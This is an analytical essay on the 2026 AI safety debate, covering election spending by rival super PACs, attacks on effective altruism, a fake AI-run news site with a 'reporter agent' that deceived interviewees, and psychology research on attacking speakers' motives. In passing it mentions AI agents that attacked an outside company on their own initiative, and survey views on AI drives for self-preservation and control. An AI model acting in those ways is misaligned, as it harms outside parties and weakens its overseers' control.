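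The analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest were very active in the backlash, but it is weaker evidence that they caused it. Johnston searched for accounts that were already pushing these arguments, so he can't say what share of all criticism they produced. One would also expect the sudden increase if critics were independently answering the most widely read post on the subject. The argument about liability law is an ordinary policy position that people can hold without attacking anyone.

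Counting posts can give a very different result from counting people. Suppose 50 critics with industry ties post 100 times each, and 950 others post twice. The 50 are 5 per cent of the critics, but they write 5,000 of the 6,900 posts, or about 72 per cent. It would be partly right to call this an industry campaign, based on the posts, and partly right to call it a public reaction with some lobbyists in it, based on the people.

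Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and says the accusation of running a campaign applies equally to the people making it. His evidence supports this modest conclusion. A similar count of posts by safety advocates would probably also have shown a jump in the same week.

### The election money

The two sides' political spending is easier to compare, because American political committees must report donations to the Federal Election Commission. Each side has a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws.

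| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Reported total raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

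The donors' figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and the fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other spending counts are lower, including a tracker's count of $79 million by AI super PACs across 68 seats, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First's own total may include items that the tracker leaves out.

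HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes Leading the Future's $125 million as the group's own figure for its whole network in the second half of 2025, when its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. After the election, the network had just over $20 million left.

The safety side is therefore well funded too, and may have spent more than its opponents. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future a candidate opposed to regulation.

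Win rates are a poor measure of either group's influence. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. In South Carolina, a riskier race, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect, who ended up supporting state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

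*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go towards elections. This condition matters less than it seems to, because a group with $40 million for other purposes and $40 million without conditions can pay for its staff and research from the first and spend all of the second on campaigns. Amodei also gave Public First $1 million himself.

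Both companies have apparent inconsistencies to explain. Critics say Anthropic lobbies for weaker rules than its chief executive proposes. OpenAI's leaders call for federal safety rules, while the group that the company's president funds opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In a Reuters report, Charlie Blaettler of the rival political group Guardrails Alliance accuses some industry leaders of paying lip service to regulation. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally. Brockman has written that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and someone who wants a single mild national law could hold his position consistently. He backed out of giving the group another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

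The donors also gave to causes well beyond AI. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Brockmans gave $50 million in all, mainly to Republican campaigns, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million. The Brockmans' total includes $25 million from Greg Brockman to a group supporting President Trump, which was the group's largest contribution in the second half of 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest*. Someone who gives that much to the president's supporters may hope for influence over AI policy, lower taxes or both, and the filings don't show which.

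### How effective altruism became a target

In mid-September 2026 the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects similar remarks. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, evidently because Anthropic limits military use of its models.

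Effective altruism began as a movement about charity. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities they can find. Some followers later came to believe that AI might destroy humanity, and many of them went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to make it safer. That brought them into conflict with an administration that fears losing its lead over China and thinks a slowdown could crash the stock market.

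They were also an easy political target, for reasons that have no bearing on whether AI companies can control their agents. In a 2024 survey, about 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Some have argued for open borders. Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, led a large investment in Anthropic in 2022. Wilcox also tells stories of groupthink and cult-like communal living in Berkeley.

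A better criticism is that a few donors with similar beliefs pay for much of the research, the advocacy and even some of the reporting. Wilcox notes that Moskovitz helps fund the Tarbell Center, which gives grants for journalism about AI and has placed fellows at newsrooms including the Guardian. Groups with the same funders and friends may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Editors could partly address this by telling readers who paid for an article.

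Defenders of AI regulation think the attacks are meant to make an ordinary policy look extreme. Johnston argues that the attacks confuse the idea that "AI should be regulated" with extremism and party politics. He has a point, since far more people worry about AI than could belong to the movement. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She adds that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The attacks on the movement may have publicised it, but Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack would explain the growth just as well.

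### From coordination to malice

People who coordinate can be sincere, so showing that a campaign was organised isn't enough to show malice. An accuser also has to show that the people involved meant to cause harm or deliberately deceived others for gain. The Stanford Review shows neither. It accepts that a slowdown might well reduce the risk of catastrophe, then asks whether safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what those motives are.

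Evidence that either side pays people for their opinions is thin. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, took this as a hint of coordination, but the similarity doesn't show that anyone paid for the posts. Safety groups have recruited people who make online videos and coached them at an event in Berkeley on how to warn audiences about rogue AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Coaching is normal in any campaign, but the creators would be deceiving viewers if they took money for particular opinions and hid it.

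Hidden money is a more substantial problem, and the most specific allegation is against Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's investigation, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks the disclosure rules. Both sides also use non-profits that can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future's is Build American AI. Anthropic announced its gifts to the other side's non-profit, but HR News says the campaign for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

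The clearest deception reported in either camp's investigations involves a fake journalist. In April 2026 Calvin received questions from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin could find no record of such a reporter, and according to Tom's Hardware the site's code contained a system for automatically contacting and interviewing people. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that only three of the site's 94 articles seemed to have a human author. PauseAI has a stake in the dispute because it campaigns against the AI companies, but Acutus' own records also refer to a "reporter agent".

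It is much less clear who was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware, Johnston found that people had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and that about half of that activity came from Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm. One of his firm's clients is a Republican consultancy whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. So part of the evidence connecting the site to Leading the Future is about two posts and a client list, which is no better than the evidence for many of The Stanford Review's links. Whoever invented "Michael Chen" knowingly deceived the people he wrote to, but nobody has shown that Moffatt, Brockman or OpenAI knew about it.

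## When does a safety concern deserve a direct answer?

Even if someone proved that one rich donor had planned every public warning about AI in 2026, voters would learn nothing about whether the models are safe. This is the basic reason to answer the concern itself. *The Duty to Object* (2018), a philosophy paper about when people ought to speak up against what others assert, gives two reasons for doing so. The first is moral, since decent people try to prevent at least some serious harms, especially when they can do so easily. The second is that members of a community owe each other help in believing what is true. Both reasons apply to sceptics as much as to worried people. If the warnings about AI are groundless, they are frightening people needlessly and may lead to bad laws, so anyone with a good reply should share it.

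Silence also affects the audience. *Obligated to Respond*, a forum post, points out that when someone doesn't answer a challenge, many onlookers conclude that the person has no answer. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* reports a similar rule of thumb among crisis communication researchers, that any response to criticism is better than none. There is much less evidence about what the response should say.

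### Do attacks on motives work?

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), the psychologists Barnes, Johnston and colleagues compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. (This is not METR's Elizabeth Barnes or the Tyler Johnston who studied the backlash.) The psychologists ran the same experiment twice, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states.

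Each participant read 24 short scientific claims, half of them decoys to hide the purpose of the study. Of the other twelve, six stood alone and six came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. The topics were invented or obscure, so that nobody would already have firm opinions. In one, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the scientist.

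The table shows how many points each kind of attack moved the average rating towards opposition, across all twelve claims. The wording in the first column is for Dr Martinez.

| Added sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He made up some of the data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He made up some of the data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
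| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a missing control group or fraud, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do the most. The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant in either group, but a sample of 199 could easily miss a small difference. The attacks on competence had no detectable effect.

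The participants had one sentence of testimony about an unfamiliar chemical and no way to check it. A vested interest is a good reason to rely less on testimony, so the result doesn't show that they were irrational. To show that attacks on motives mislead people, an experiment would have to give them a full argument they could examine, then test whether a remark about the speaker still changed their minds. It would also help to know whether a good reply restores belief, but nobody replied in this experiment.

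The second experiment deliberately repeated the first, but the same researchers ran it. Ralph Barnes himself told PsyPost (2018) that it was necessary to wait for some form of replication. The closest later studies tested related questions instead of repeating the design.

Gierth and Bromme (2019), in *Attacking science on social media*, used topics on which people already had opinions, including homeopathy, genetically modified food and childhood vaccination. Participants saw Facebook posts with hostile comments about the researchers' methods, expertise or motives, or about the complexity of the subject. Their existing attitudes determined how they judged the comments, the claims and the source. People now have opinions about AI too, so a new accusation against Amodei may mostly persuade those who already distrust him.

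van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, looked at the critic's interests instead. In three experiments with 320 participants in total, people read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. Sometimes the critic had something to gain, such as a job with a company that makes weight-loss pills. The students took some notice of this, but an online sample and a sample of the Australian public largely ignored it. All three groups trusted the original scientist more when the critic worked in a different field.

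Any comparison is tentative because the two sets of experiments differ in several ways. But in the first, a separate sentence made an accusation about the scientist's money, while in the second, the critic's employer appeared only as part of a job title. A speaker's vested interest may reduce people's trust mainly when somebody points it out. If so, readers who have often heard that Anthropic profits from alarm may not be as skeptical of an investor who says there is nothing to worry about.

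Attacking someone's motives is also easier than answering their argument. A critic only needs to know who employs them, whereas finding a flaw in a safety argument can take weeks. If both have about the same effect on the audience, people with a weak case will prefer the attack. Such attacks can work just as well against true claims. For example, Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites accuse biomedical researchers of having conflicts of interest.

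### Why nobody can answer everything

No one could fulfil a duty to answer every warning. *Obligated to Respond* gives the example of a false claim that takes ten seconds to make and ten minutes to refute. Someone who made such claims for an hour would create 60 hours of work for anyone who tried to refute them all.

Answering can also do harm. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, argues that philosophers have overlooked the risks to onlookers, including the risk that public debate makes a baseless claim look respectable. McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs*, is more favourable to engagement. She thinks there are often good reasons to talk even to people who believe debunked conspiracy theories, but she too holds that engagement is worthwhile only under certain conditions.

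Some philosophers go further and defend acting against harmful dissent. In *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, Nash argues that this is sometimes reasonable, replying to Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who think it is misguided and dangerous. Their dispute is about cases like climate change, where dissenters oppose a well-established body of science. The AI Impacts survey found no such consensus among AI researchers, so neither side of the AI safety debate can treat the other as cranks who reject settled science.

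The size of the danger doesn't create a duty to answer either, because anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous. Suppose a man says his neighbour's computer will destroy the world unless the government seizes it. If the chance that he is right is one in a million, seizing it saves 8,000 lives on average. If an official thinks one in a million is too generous, the man can add a trillion future people to the total. Another man can then claim that seizing the computer is what will destroy the world, and the official can't use the size of the stakes to choose between them. The same thing happens in the AI debate when one person says a pause is needed to prevent extinction and another says it would lead to a permanent dictatorship.

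### A test for deciding what to answer

Answering a claim is worthwhile when it is likely enough to change an important decision. That depends on four things: the chance that the claim is true (p), the loss that acting on it would prevent (s), the chance that nobody has dealt with it already (n), and the chance that looking into it would settle the matter (c). If the inquiry costs k, it is worth making when

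p × s × n × c > k.

Suppose an engineer tells a government agency that a new model can help amateurs break into power stations. The agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she is right, and that a warning in time would prevent $1 billion of damage. There is an even chance that nobody has checked, and a 40 per cent chance that a month's work would settle it. The inquiry is worth 0.05 × $1 billion × 0.5 × 0.4, or $10 million. If it costs $100,000, the agency should go ahead, even if the engineer is selling security software. (All these figures are invented.)

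The formula's one serious weakness is that the man with the dangerous neighbour can make s as large as he likes. An official therefore has to judge plausibility first, by asking whether the evidence would justify looking into an ordinary danger, such as a faulty brake. If it wouldn't, claiming greater damage should not strengthen the case. If it would, the official should use the stakes to decide how quickly and thoroughly to investigate.

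Whether a concern is new matters because once someone has answered it well, others can cite that answer. For example, a sceptic who agrees with the essay Matthew Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares can refer to it instead of writing a new reply. But new events may make an old answer inadequate. Before July 2026, a sceptic could say that agents had never attacked an outside company on their own initiative, which they can no longer say.

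Whether anyone can check a claim often depends on who holds the evidence. When a company holds the records, as with Anthropic's figures on its own research, that is a reason to demand access, not to dismiss the claim. But if no observation could contradict a theory, the only useful reply may be to ask its supporters what would change their minds.

Here is how the test applies to some claims from both sides.

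| Claim | Plausible on ordinary evidence? | Has anything changed recently? | Can anyone check it? | What it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't reliably control their agents | Yes | The July attack | Yes, with access to company records | A full answer now |
| AI will almost certainly kill everyone | The danger is, the near-certainty isn't | The attack bears on it only slightly | Only in part | One careful answer, revised as evidence arrives |
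| Safety rules will shut out small companies | Yes, it has happened in other industries | Each bill has new details | Yes, from the bill's thresholds | An answer for each bill |
| A 90-day wait would give China the lead | Yes, if the lead is short | Estimates of the lead keep changing | Partly | An estimate of the lead and of what the wait would cost |
| Effective altruists planned the events of 2026 | Not on the evidence so far | New reports, but no plan | Yes, if someone produces the messages | A request for the messages |

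The speaker's motives don't appear in the table. They matter for testimony, but a greedy person can be right about a faulty brake.

The duty to answer is also greater for people who are trying to decide what happens to everyone else. A senator who votes on a waiting period, or a lobbyist paid to stop one, should be able to say why the danger does or doesn't justify the wait. Someone who makes a rude remark about Amodei over dinner has no such duty.

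### Did Tabarrok answer the case for regulation?

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an answer to a safety concern. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes a blog about economic progress, argued that governments would make the danger from AI worse. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous or attack anyone's motives.

He reasoned that politicians respond to voters, and most of the people extinction would harm live abroad or haven't been born. Governments also want powerful AI for their armies and police. He says they cracked down on civilian use of nuclear technology while racing each other to build weapons. Organised groups also get the rules they want. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's remark about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

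Tabarrok thinks even a very successful safety campaign could backfire. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that the environmental movement helped bring about. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, so it now holds back the switch to clean energy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, replied that the post didn't engage with the arguments for regulation. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often fails, but they think a world without it is "even more doomed". He asked Tabarrok what he expected to happen if nobody regulated AI.

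Kokotajlo was partly right, because showing that governments are bad at something doesn't show that companies would be better, and Tabarrok said little about that comparison. When a reader asked why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit, Tabarrok answered that owners do look ahead. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't ruin his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But that price doesn't reflect damage to the neighbours, just as the price of an AI company wouldn't reflect most of the damage from a catastrophe. Tabarrok himself accepts that companies do large amounts of harm to others.

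But Kokotajlo's first reply wasn't an answer either, because supporters can know about government failure without having a way around it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture might increase the danger, although Kokotajlo remembered raising the subject with him many times. Ngo also distrusted the idea of trying something risky because the alternative is worse, and he feared that strong regulation could lead to totalitarianism.

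Kokotajlo compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without treatment. The comparison helps explain why he and Ngo disagreed. Suppose an operation kills 30 per cent of patients and cures the rest. It is worth having if the patient has an 80 per cent chance of dying untreated, but not if the chance is 10 per cent. Two people who agree about how badly governments perform can therefore reach opposite conclusions about regulation if one puts the risk from AI at 80 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

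The discussion improved a lot once the participants made specific proposals. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal was that companies should publish what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems will behave, so that anyone can criticise their reasoning. At the other extreme, a single United Nations project would do all AGI research, and member countries would vote on each major training run. Kokotajlo would also have welcomed a pause, partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to capture than a complicated one.

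Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, then argued that a one-year pause would need to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be justified, because about 0.7 per cent of people die each year. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and thought a well-timed pause would easily exceed it. Barnett found that possible but doubted the reasons people gave. The threshold is high because it assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death that year. If AI prevented 5 million deaths a year, the pause would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points.

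Tabarrok's objection met the test above, so it deserved the answer it eventually got. It was plausible, the stakes were high, and people could check parts of it as governments began to act. He wrote that no government was close to considering rules against AI acting on its own aims, which is no longer true. His warning about military ambitions has held up better, since the Department of War named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its models.

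Forum readers treated him less fairly than Kokotajlo did. Some downvoted the post, and one explained that it seemed mostly ideological. Another protested that people with dissenting opinions take such votes as a sign to stay away.

### Distrusting the speaker and checking the claim

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and war, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In this statement, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody can really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that Congress should still act urgently. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities that AI affects most.

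This is a much better response than either believing the company heads or ignoring the danger because they mentioned it. But if nobody can trust what they say, their warning about AI is little reason to believe it is dangerous. Greer needs other evidence, and the statement doesn't supply any. It could have cited the Hugging Face attack and the independent reports on it.

The statement also says the company heads called for a "pause", although Amodei had explicitly rejected one. Greer wants rules that prevent harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. Those are sensible aims, but they conflict when the dangerous model is open-weight. Whoever drafts a bill will have to resolve that conflict, since a short press statement can't.

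### When proponents dismiss by motive

People who warn about AI also point to their critics' motives instead of answering them. While defending the movement against that charge, Alexander dismisses LeCun's lack of worry with a remark in brackets about his AI company. He doesn't say what LeCun's reasons are or why they are wrong.

LeCun also does fairly well on the test Alexander uses to defend Amodei, which is whether someone held the opinion before having the company. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported in February 2025 that LeCun put the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and he started his company later. He did have a commercial interest at the time, because he was working for Meta, but so did Amodei, who was working for OpenAI when he gave the 2017 interview that Alexander cites in his favour.

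In Alexander's defence, his subject was whether companies had invented the danger, so where each expert worked was relevant. It would still have been fairer to count LeCun as one expert who disagrees. A direct answer to people like him would address their reasons. One common reason is that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, a view shared by 37 per cent of the experts Field surveyed.

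Another way to avoid answering sceptics is to say that they haven't done the reading. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. One term the survey covered was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents knew the fewest such terms.

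This is useful evidence that some experts have rejected the argument without meeting it in detail, and explaining it to them would be worthwhile. But unfamiliarity may be a result of scepticism as well as a cause, since people don't usually study ideas they find silly. Some of Field's respondents also knew the idea without the name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while only 37 per cent knew even a little about the term. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they need to read more too.
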